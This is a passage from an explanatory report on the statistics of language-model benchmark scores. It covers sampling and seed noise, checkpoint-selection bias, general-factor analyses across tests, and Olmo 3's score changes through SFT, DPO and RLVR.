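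Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, with a paired error of 0.7. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, with paired errors of 2.1 and 1.7. Only Galleon's lead is clear, even though Dreadnought is ahead on two of the three tests. Dreadnought's lead on MGSM would also have looked clear if Miller had treated the test's translations as independent.

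### What repeated runs can remove

Averaging several runs of the same test reduces the error from randomly sampled answers. It does not reduce the error from the choice of questions, since every run uses the same ones. If xᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly and the tester averages K answers to each question, the variance of the score is

[variance of xᵢ across questions + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / K] / n.

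Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, xᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with one answer per question, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

He also calculates the smallest true difference that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Increasing K from 1 to 10 lowers this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Both figures are slightly too high, since his assumed correlation of 0.5 between the models gives 12.9 and 6.8. Either way, ten full runs of GPQA Diamond could easily miss a real change of five points.

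Wang's figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, at a score of about 50%, show how much pairing and averaging achieve together.

| Method | SE of the difference | Difference needed for the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

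Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, are less optimistic about averaging. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems and found that even unlimited repetition would narrow a score's confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average away. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues calculated this limit for single scores, where most of the uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and pairing removes most of that uncertainty. They also used a low temperature of 0.3, and Wang finds that answer sampling matters more at 0.7 to 1.

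Always taking the most probable token makes reruns agree but does not make the score more precise. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem might then solve it every time, and a model with a 40% chance might never solve it. In Miller's example, where the chances of solving each question are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated runs can't reduce it.

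Scores vary much more between runs on some of the six tests than on others. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found average standard deviations of 1.48 points on GPQA, 0.46 on HumanEval+, 0.25 on MATH and 0.22 on MMLU. The HumanEval+ figure is low partly because each run already averages ten answers per problem. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond over five runs of Qwen3-1.7B, and nearly the same after further training.

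Given these errors, Olmo 3 Think 7B's gains of 3.0 points on MMLU and 2.7 on MATH in its last training stage are too large to be chance, but its losses of 1.5 points on HumanEval+ and 2.4 on GPQA could be. Each GPQA score is an average of three runs, so answer sampling alone gives the difference between two scores an error of about 1.2 points, and the choice of questions adds to that.

### When a reported gain disappears

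Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on MATH-500 and two mathematics contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Scores varied between runs by up to 15 points on AIME, which has only 30 problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC, which has 40. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The team recommends at least ten runs for tests this small.

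They then retested models that other groups had made by training DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B further with reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
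| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15% that the Open-RS developers had reported on several contests, and found robust improvements only for DeepScaleR. Their verdict on STILL-3 may be too harsh. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, so the model's six-point gain on AIME is more than answer sampling would normally produce. However, 30 problems are probably too few to show whether the gain would carry over to other problems.

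### Training the same model twice

Fine-tuning also involves chance. A training seed determines random choices such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models. This variation matters a great deal for a claim that a training method improves models in general, though not for whether one finished model is better than its predecessor. Measuring it requires repeating the training with different seeds, because rerunning the test on one finished model can't reveal it.

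The size of this variation differs widely between studies. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E2B with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.1 points on MMLU and 1.0 on GPQA Diamond when the model reasoned before answering. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents did the fine-tuning, most deviations were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9 on code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used greedy decoding, so all differences between runs came from training. These differences were about twice the ±3.4 points that the choice of 1,000 questions would explain.

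Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. But training is expensive, and even three runs are not standard. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, averaged results over three seeds for their 4-billion-parameter models in one set of experiments but trained the smaller ones only once per teacher model.

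### How choosing a checkpoint creates trade-offs

Using six tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If tuning changed nothing and the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one difference would pass the 5% threshold.

Selection makes this worse, because developers usually save several checkpoints (versions of the model from different moments or settings of training) and keep the one that scores best. Ettinger and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and used their own set of tests to pick the best SFT and DPO candidates.

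Suppose ten checkpoints all have the same abilities as the model before tuning, and every measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the checkpoint with the best HumanEval score will seem to have gained about 3.1 points. Its other five scores are each as likely to fall as to rise, so the chance that at least one falls is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. The developer would probably report that tuning improved coding but weakened another ability, although no ability had changed.

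Choosing the checkpoint with the best average over all six tests reduces the problem but does not solve it. The error of that average is 2/√6, or 0.8 points, so the chosen checkpoint's average will be about 1.3 points too high. Its individual scores still vary around that average, and each has about a 32% chance of being lower than the original model's. Typically, four scores would seem to rise and two to fall. An error of 2 points is realistic for one run of GPQA Diamond. On MMLU and MATH, where runs differ by a few tenths of a point, the false trade-offs would be much smaller.

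If a training stage starts from a checkpoint that scored high by chance, the scores will tend to fall back to their true level, and the stage will seem to have made the model worse. This may have contributed to the lower HumanEval+ and GPQA scores after Olmo 3 Think 7B's last stage.

Rerunning the chosen checkpoint removes the luck in its sampled answers, but the checkpoint may still happen to suit those particular questions. It is safer to choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and report its score on another, as *PragReST* (2026) does. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same separation for choosing prompts, after finding that the winning prompt's own score can be too high.

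Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on leaderboards, where the selection is among different models. They ranked the models on half of each test's questions and then scored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points. Their correction, which estimates the winner's luck by re-ranking the models on many random samples of the questions, reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

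Developers can also make the choice less random by averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) finds that, with this averaging, comparisons partway through training better predict which model will be ahead at the end.

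## Do models that score well on one test score well on the others?

Models that score well on one test usually score well on the others. If one model beats another at competition mathematics, it will probably also beat it at school science and at writing Python functions. But the models in such comparisons differ greatly in size and age, whereas a model and its fine-tuned version are the same size and share nearly all of their training. Two tests can therefore rank a hundred models in nearly the same order, even if fine-tuning one of those models raises its score on only one of the tests.

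### How closely the scores agree

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight tests, including MMLU, ARC, MATH and HumanEval, had enough models in common to compare. In all 28 pairs of these tests, models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other. The average correlation was 0.82, where 1 means the scores on two tests rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The lowest correlation, 0.42, was between MATH and WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

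Epoch AI compared the order in which 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was only slightly higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for two from different categories (0.68). (Its notes on method give 15 benchmarks and swap the 0.79 and 0.68, apparently by mistake.) Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

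### One number for many tests

If scores on all the tests rise and fall together, a single number per model should account for most of the variation in scores. Principal component analysis finds the best such number. It first takes the scores on each test, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so each test has a variance of 1 and K tests have a total variance of K. It then finds the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by K is the share of the total variation it explains. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

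If the weights are equal and the average correlation between tests is r, the first component explains a share of

[1 + (K − 1) × r] / K.

With five unrelated tests the share would be 20%, and with five perfectly correlated tests it would be 100%.

Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first principal component explained 90% of the variation in these scores, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 between tests. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so the component is close to a plain average of the standardised scores. Researchers call such a component a general factor, after a similar pattern in human intelligence tests, where the first component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation.

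Studies with more models also find one dominant dimension, though usually a somewhat weaker one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 open models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main dimension explained only about half. That analysis included tests of vision and agentic work, and left out benchmarks from before 2023. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores with estimates based on similar models.

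Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores share a dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, mathematics, coding and science require separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the effects of fine-tuning would differ. Training a model only on mathematics should improve its coding in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

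### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI finds weak evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on this component tend to do well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding at the time.

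After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on his five tests, MATH and GPQA were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). But seven of the ten correlations were now negative. He interprets the negative correlations as signs of trade-offs, for instance between knowledge and code.

The negative correlations are mostly a result of arithmetic. Because the first component is close to an average of the five scores, a model's five deviations from it must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. Five deviations of equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence of a trade-off between knowledge and coding ability. The link between MATH and GPQA could be more informative, but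 it was unstable, falling from 0.92 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 0.13 among those from the following six months.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. On four tests (the same five without GPQA), the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among the four models released after that. In that last period, developers introduced reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Krakauer suggests that developers had begun to specialise.

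Four models are too few to support the last figure. Even if their scores were unrelated random numbers, the first component for four models and four tests would typically explain around 60%. Krakauer calls the result descriptive because no significance test is possible with so few models. Saturation on MMLU and HumanEval may also have contributed. When scores are only a few points apart, chance accounts for more of the differences, which lowers the correlations. The earlier part of the decline has better support because it also appears on all five tests, where the figure falls from 92% to 77%. But each of those figures comes from seven models, so one or two unusual models could have produced much of the drop.

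### Do size and release date explain the agreement?

Newer and larger models are better at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will correlate in a sample that runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures.

To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71. So even among models from the same period, those that score well on one test tend to score well on others.

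Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did the same for model size. He used 4,395 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, but only 19 groups of tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which includes logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The average rank correlation between the tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed the part that the number of parameters predicts.

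Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In his simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. When he included size in the model and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and ceilings, two factors replaced it, accounting for 41% and 36%. But rescaling without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence, and suggests that size explains part of the agreement but by no means all of it.

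Whether this is a flaw depends on how the correlations are used. Someone choosing a model to download can reasonably rely on larger models tending to be better at both science and code. But fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size, so a correlation that comes from differences in size can't be used to predict what fine-tuning will do.

Krakauer's scores have another weakness: they come from developers' reports, model cards and outside testers that used different protocols. Random differences in protocol would lower the correlations, but a developer who chooses favourable settings for every test would raise them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided the problem by using scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model itself in the same way. In a snapshot from July 2026, the first component explained 79% of the variation across 12 tests and 96 model configurations (some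 of them the same model with different reasoning settings). Mixed protocols are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their result and Zhu's are not independent.

Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's data. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu also predicted scores on each of four tests of professional and agentic work from the other 11 tests. A simple average of those 11 predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. The extra factors helped with the linear methods that fitted best, but not with methods based on decision trees. So one number captures most of the differences between these models, but it probably misses some further structure.

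### One general ability and one for each test

A sample of thousands of models can contain far fewer independent cases. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tunes or mixtures of a few base models. Suppose it held 500 fine-tunes of a weak base model and 500 of a strong one, each scoring about the same as its base model. Scores on the tests would correlate strongly across the 1,000 entries, but the correlation would reflect little more than the difference between the two base models.

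Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to account for this in an analysis of over 4,000 models from the leaderboard's second version. They used a bifactor model, which gives every language model one general ability and a separate ability for each test. The probability of a correct answer to a question is

σ(a × g + c × s − b),

where g is the general ability, s is the ability specific to that test, and b is the question's difficulty. The numbers a and c control how much the question depends on each ability, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a = c = 1 and b = 0, a model with g = 1 and s = 0 has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If s drops to −1, the chance is 50%, the same as for a model with g = 0 and s = 0. Two models can therefore have the same score on a test for different reasons.

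The team then estimated how these abilities vary with a model's size and type of training, while allowing for differences between the groups that submitted the models. The tests include GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the hardest level of MATH. The other three are BBH, IFEval (which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit) and MuSR (long puzzles such as murder mysteries).

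The first four columns of numbers in the table are estimates by Hardy and colleagues. "Chat template" refers to models tested with the markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns. The team treats the use of these markers as a sign of instruction tuning. The "chat model" and "base model" estimates are both relative to entries that belong to none of the listed types, so the difference between them matters more than either figure. The last column is the sum of the template and chat-model estimates, minus the base-model estimate. The figures are in the units of the hidden abilities, not percentage points.

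| Ability | Ten times more parameters | Chat template | Chat model | Base model | Chat model with template vs. base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | +1.05 | −0.22 | −1.05 | −1.19 | −0.08 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | +1.82 | −0.84 | −0.86 | +1.84 |
| MATH, level 5 | +0.13 | +0.29 | −0.92 | −0.61 | −0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.52 | +0.08 | −0.31 | −0.40 | +0.17 |
| GPQA | +0.07 | −0.66 | +0.42 | +0.14 | −0.38 |
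| MuSR | +0.04 | −1.03 | +0.52 | +0.70 | −1.21 |
| BBH | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Having more parameters is mainly associated with higher general ability, plus an additional gain on MMLU-Pro. By contrast, instruction-tuned chat models with a template have almost the same general ability as base models of the same size, but they do much better on IFEval and worse on MuSR and GPQA than that ability would predict. The template accounts for most of this difference and is associated with gains on IFEval and MATH and losses on GPQA and MuSR. Models tuned for a particular domain, which the table leaves out, were also close to base models in general ability, with an estimate of −1.16.

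Some of these opposite changes are better established than others. Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis on many random selections of questions and gave each estimate a reliability between 0 and 1. The reliability of the template's estimated effect was 0.99 on IFEval and 0.86 on MATH, but only 0.44 on GPQA and 0.47 on MuSR. A reliability below 0.5 means the estimate varied by more than its own size, so the loss on GPQA may not be real.

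Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may impair the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires. Another possible explanation is how the leaderboard scores its tests. On IFEval and MATH the model writes its answer, while on GPQA and MuSR the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. A template could improve scores on the tests with written answers and disturb those probabilities without changing the model's reasoning. Hardy and colleagues also warn that none of their estimates are causal. Submitters labelled their own models and may have chosen to tune models that already differed.

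Even so, the test-specific parts matter a lot at the top of the leaderboard. Ranking the models by general ability instead of average score produced a similar overall order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% by average score was also in the top 1% by general ability. Some of the others had probably been lucky, and some were strong on particular tests.

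### Why correlated scores can go with uncorrelated changes

Strong agreement across models seems hard to square with cases such as Olmo 3 Think 7B, whose MATH score rose in a training stage in which its HumanEval+ score fell. A simpler version of the bifactor model shows that there is no contradiction. Suppose that

score = general part + test-specific part,

where the general part is the same for all tests and the specific parts are independent of it and of each other. If the general part has a standard deviation of G between models and each specific part has a standard deviation of S, the correlation between any two tests is

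r = G² / (G² + S²).

The same formula applies to changes in scores, with G and S now describing how much each part changes from one fine-tuning run to another. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| What varies | G | S | Correlation between two tests | Chance that two tests point in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of many different models | 15 points | 5 points | 0.90 | 14% |
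| Scores of models of similar size and age | 5 points | 5 points | 0.50 | 33% |
| Changes from fine-tuning | 2 points | 4 points | 0.20 | 44% |

In the first row, the correlation is 225/250 = 0.90, because the models differ far more in general ability than in their strengths on particular tests. In the last row, it is 4/20 = 0.20, because tuning barely changes general ability and most of the variation in score changes is specific to each test. The last column assumes normal distributions and, for fine-tuning, an average change of zero. If two tests correlate at 0.90, they rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders 14% of the time. If the changes correlate at 0.20, one score rises while the other falls in 44% of runs, and all six scores move in the same direction in only about 11%.

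The two correlations also lead to very different predictions. With the invented numbers, a model that scores 10 points above the mean on MATH would, on average, score 9 points above the mean on HumanEval, while a model that gains 10 points on MATH through fine-tuning would gain only 2 on HumanEval.

Chance weakens the correlation between changes in score more than the correlation between the scores themselves. An independent error of 3 points would lower the correlation between scores from 0.90 to 0.87, but the same error in the changes would lower their correlation from 0.20 to 0.14.

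The estimates from Hardy and colleagues roughly follow the pattern of the invented example. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the general ability by 1.05 and no specific ability by more than 0.52. Base models and chat models with a template differ by 0.08 in the general ability but by up to 1.84 in the specific abilities.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*, directly measured how fine-tuning changes test scores. In their main comparison, they trained ten base models, each with about seven billion parameters, separately on ten datasets, using 1,000 examples every time. They recorded how each model's scores changed on 12 tests, including MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. About five principal components explained 90% of the variation in these changes, whereas in Krakauer's data a single component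 explained 90% of the variation in the scores themselves.

This comparison is rough because twelve tests leave more room for separate dimensions than five do, and changes from so little training are noisy. But the number of tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* reports that three components explained about 97% of the variation in scores on a broad set of tests. The changes in the study by Harada and colleagues were also far from random. MATH and GSM8K scores tended to move together in all the models, so the specific parts of related tests are not fully independent, although the simple formula assumes they are.

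Test scores can stop agreeing even among models that have not been fine-tuned, if the models are similar enough. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. Among models with 240 million parameters, a mixture that raised the score on one test often lowered scores on others in the same category. Among models with a billion parameters, scores on tests in the same category more often rose together. With only nine mixtures, the correlation between any two tests is very uncertain, and the models are tiny by current standards. Still, comparing models of the same size prevents the general advantage of larger models from hiding differences between the tests.

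Models may rank differently on different tests partly because of how well their training prepared them for each kind of question. GSM8K and MathQA both consist of mathematical word problems, yet *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models rank quite differently on the two. After every model received the same kind of preparation for each test, the rankings agreed much more closely.

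## Which scores rise and which fall at each stage of instruction tuning?

In 2022, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They tuned GPT-3 on example answers and then with reinforcement learning on people's preferences. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but it scored lower on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning.

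Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google found a narrower loss the same year in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. When they tuned PaLM on many tasks without written reasoning, it became worse at questions that need a chain of thought. Adding nine datasets with written reasoning removed the loss. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Yizhong Wang, Hamish Ivison and colleagues tuned LLaMA models on twelve instruction datasets, and no single dataset gave the best results on every test. Data with written reasoning was especially helpful for GSM8K, and a set of coding instructions was especially helpful for HumanEval.

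These studies mostly compared a starting model with a finished one, which doesn't show when a score changed. In 2025 Ettinger and colleagues published the scores of their Olmo 3 models after every stage of instruction tuning.

### Olmo 3 Instruct after each stage

Olmo 3 has two main lines of models. Think models write long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The team used four of the six tests, with HumanEval+ in place of HumanEval, and the table shows the Instruct scores on those four.

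| Model | Stage | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | SFT | 74.4% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 41.3% |
| | DPO | 86.6% | 85.7% | 81.9% | 47.9% |
| | RLVR | 93.4% | 86.7% | 80.9% | 48.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SFT | 65.1% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 30.0% |
| | DPO | 79.6% | 72.9% | 69.1% | 37.9% |
| | RLVR | 87.3% | 77.2% | 69.1% | 40.4% |

Every score ended higher than after SFT, but MATH gained about 20 points and MMLU only about two. DPO raised all four scores in both models. RLVR raised MATH again but left MMLU unchanged in the smaller model and lowered it slightly in the larger one.

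Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. To be at least twice the standard error, a change has to reach around 0.7 points on MMLU, 1.2 on MATH and 4.7 on GPQA (if the team used all 448 questions). In the 32B model, both gains on MATH, both changes on MMLU and the 6.6-point gain on GPQA after DPO meet these thresholds. The 4.9-point gain on HumanEval+ after DPO is probably real too, since the team averaged ten answers per problem. After RLVR, the gains of 1.0 points on HumanEval+ and 0.7 on GPQA can't be distinguished from chance. The one-point fall on MMLU is better established than either of these gains because it amounts to about 140 questions, while 0.7 points on GPQA is three.

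MATH may have gained most from RLVR partly because 37% of the RLVR prompts for the Instruct models were mathematics and only 12% were code. MATH scores also rise when a model writes more, according to Ettinger's team, which deliberately kept answers short at the DPO stage. In the chat data, the team used only pairs in which the better and worse answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7B model ended up better after RLVR than one tuned without the limit.

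MMLU scores also did not reflect a change in factual recall. PopQA, another test in the Olmo suite, consists of short questions about particular people, places and works. DPO raised PopQA scores by 4 to 5 points in all four Olmo models (two Instruct and two Think), and RLVR then lowered them by 1.0 to 6.6 points. Scores vary by only about 0.2 points between runs, so random sampling of answers does not explain these changes. They may not reflect changes in knowledge either, since a longer answer has more chances to contain the expected name.

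### The loss that the stage table leaves out

The table starts after SFT, so it doesn't show what SFT did. The team tested its base models under other protocols, so their scores can't be compared directly with those in the table. But the team started the Instruct models' SFT from the Think model that had just completed its own SFT, rather than from a base model, and tested both under the same protocol.

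| 7B model | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Think SFT | 94.4% | 88.2% | 74.9% | 45.8% |
| After Instruct SFT | 65.1% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 30.0% |
| After Instruct DPO and RLVR | 87.3% | 77.2% | 69.1% | 40.4% |

The second round of SFT lowered every score, including MATH by 29 points. These are the largest changes at any stage of Olmo 3, and they happened mostly because the model stopped writing long reasoning. The team had removed the reasoning from the training examples so that the model would answer quickly. DPO and RLVR then recovered about three quarters of the loss on MATH and two thirds on GPQA, but only a quarter on MMLU. The final Instruct model still scores well below the model it came from, although someone who saw only the Instruct table would conclude that instruction tuning steadily improved it.

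The earlier training on reasoning still helped. An intermediate 7B Instruct model that the team trained without it scored 5.6 points lower on MATH, 4.9 lower on HumanEval+ and 4.7 lower on GPQA. The two models' answers were about equally long, so the advantage did not come from writing more.

### Olmo 3 Think: a last stage that partly reverses the one before

The Think models were already near the top of MATH and HumanEval+ after SFT, so their scores moved much less.

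| Model | Stage | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT | 94.4% | 88.2% | 74.9% | 45.8% |
| | DPO | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.8% | 48.6% |
| | RLVR | 95.1% | 89.9% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | SFT | 95.6% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| | DPO | 95.9% | 91.6% | 85.2% | 57.6% |
| | RLVR, 750 steps | 96.1% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 58.1% |
| | RLVR, 2,300 steps | 96.2% | 91.5% | 86.4% | 56.7% |

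In RLVR, the last stage of the 7B model's training, only the gains on MATH and MMLU are clearly larger than sampling error. The falls on HumanEval+ and GPQA look less like a trade-off when compared with the DPO results. DPO had raised HumanEval+ by 3.2 points and GPQA by 2.8 and lowered MATH by 2.0, and RLVR partly or wholly reversed all three changes. From SFT to the finished model, only MMLU gained much, at 2.9 points, while HumanEval+ gained 1.7, MATH 0.7 and GPQA 0.4.

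A separate comparison gives some idea of which changes would recur. The team applied 1,000 steps of RLVR to the 7B model, once after DPO and once directly after SFT, and ran each test once.

| Starting point | Change on MMLU | Change on HumanEval+ | Change on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +2.5 | −0.3 | −3.1 |
| After DPO | +3.1 | −1.5 | +1.6 |

MMLU rose from both starting points, so this RLVR recipe probably raises this model's MMLU score. GPQA fell from one starting point and rose from the other. The finished model also started from the DPO checkpoint, and its GPQA score fell, so there is no good evidence that RLVR makes the model worse at science. HumanEval+ fell by 1.5 points both here and in the finished model, but both comparisons start from the same score of 91.4%. If that score was high by chance, that would explain both falls.

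A training stage can change a model a lot while barely changing its scores on these four tests. In the 32B model, tripling the length of RLVR changed those scores by at most 1.4 points. The largest change was on GPQA, for which the team reports a final score of 56.7% in one table and 57.5% in another. Over the same training, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%.

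Scores depend on the training method as well as the data. Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of the 7B model on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model on MMLU and GPQA. Further SFT on these answers lowered MMLU from 76.1% to 72.6%, GPQA from 45.1% to 40.2% and HumanEval+ from 88.1% to 83.4%. In a separate experiment, they paired each answer with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO. This raised GPQA to 48.4% and HumanEval+ to 91.5%, but lowered MMLU slightly to 75.5%. They suspect that imitating the Qwen3 32B answers did harm because those answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from, but that the contrast with much worse answers was still useful.

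### Adding one kind of data at a time

A stage normally mixes many kinds of data, so the stage tables can't show which kind changed which score. To find out, the team tuned OLMo 2, the previous generation, on a basic mix of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 examples of one other kind added.

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
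| Basic mix | 6.6% | 30.1% | 23.2% | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| + mathematics | 14.2% | 39.7% | 18.3% | 49.9% | 29.2% |
| + code | 6.9% | 28.2% | 26.8% | 51.1% | 25.0% |
| + science | 8.3% | 34.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% | 28.1% |
| + precise instructions | 7.9% | 42.2% | 14.6% | 51.4% | 25.5% |
| + safety | 6.5% | 28.2% | 14.0% | 51.7% | 24.8% |
| + multilingual chat | 6.9% | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.9% | 28.1% |
| + older language tasks (Flan) | 6.6% | 34.7% | 21.3% | 51.9% | 26.8% |
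| + real user chats | 6.9% | 32.2% | 23.2% | 51.9% | 23.7% |

Adding mathematics data more than doubled the MATH score, and no other kind of data raised it nearly as much. The same addition lowered HumanEval+ from 23.2% to 18.3%, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size. Every HumanEval+ score in this experiment equals a whole number of the 164 problems, so each model apparently made one attempt per problem. The drop is from 38 solved problems to 30, or about one and a half standard errors.

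The losses from safety data (38 to 23) and from precise instructions (38 to 24) are larger than sampling error alone would normally cause. Only adding code raised HumanEval+, and six of the eight additions lowered it. This may be because code made up a smaller share of the training whenever the team added something else. But the results show only one training run per mix, so some of the differences may come from the run and not the data.

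Adding safety data raised MMLU by 1.7 points and lowered HumanEval+ by 9.2. Seven of the eight additions raised MMLU by 1 to 3.4 points, whatever their subject, though science data raised it most. The larger amount of training is therefore a simpler explanation for the MMLU gain than a special link between safety and knowledge.

GPQA can't distinguish these nine models. Their scores range from 23.7% to 29.2%, and random guessing would average 25%. If all nine had guessed on 448 questions, the best would typically have scored about 28%. The 4-point rise on GPQA with mathematics data is therefore very weak evidence that mathematics helps with science.

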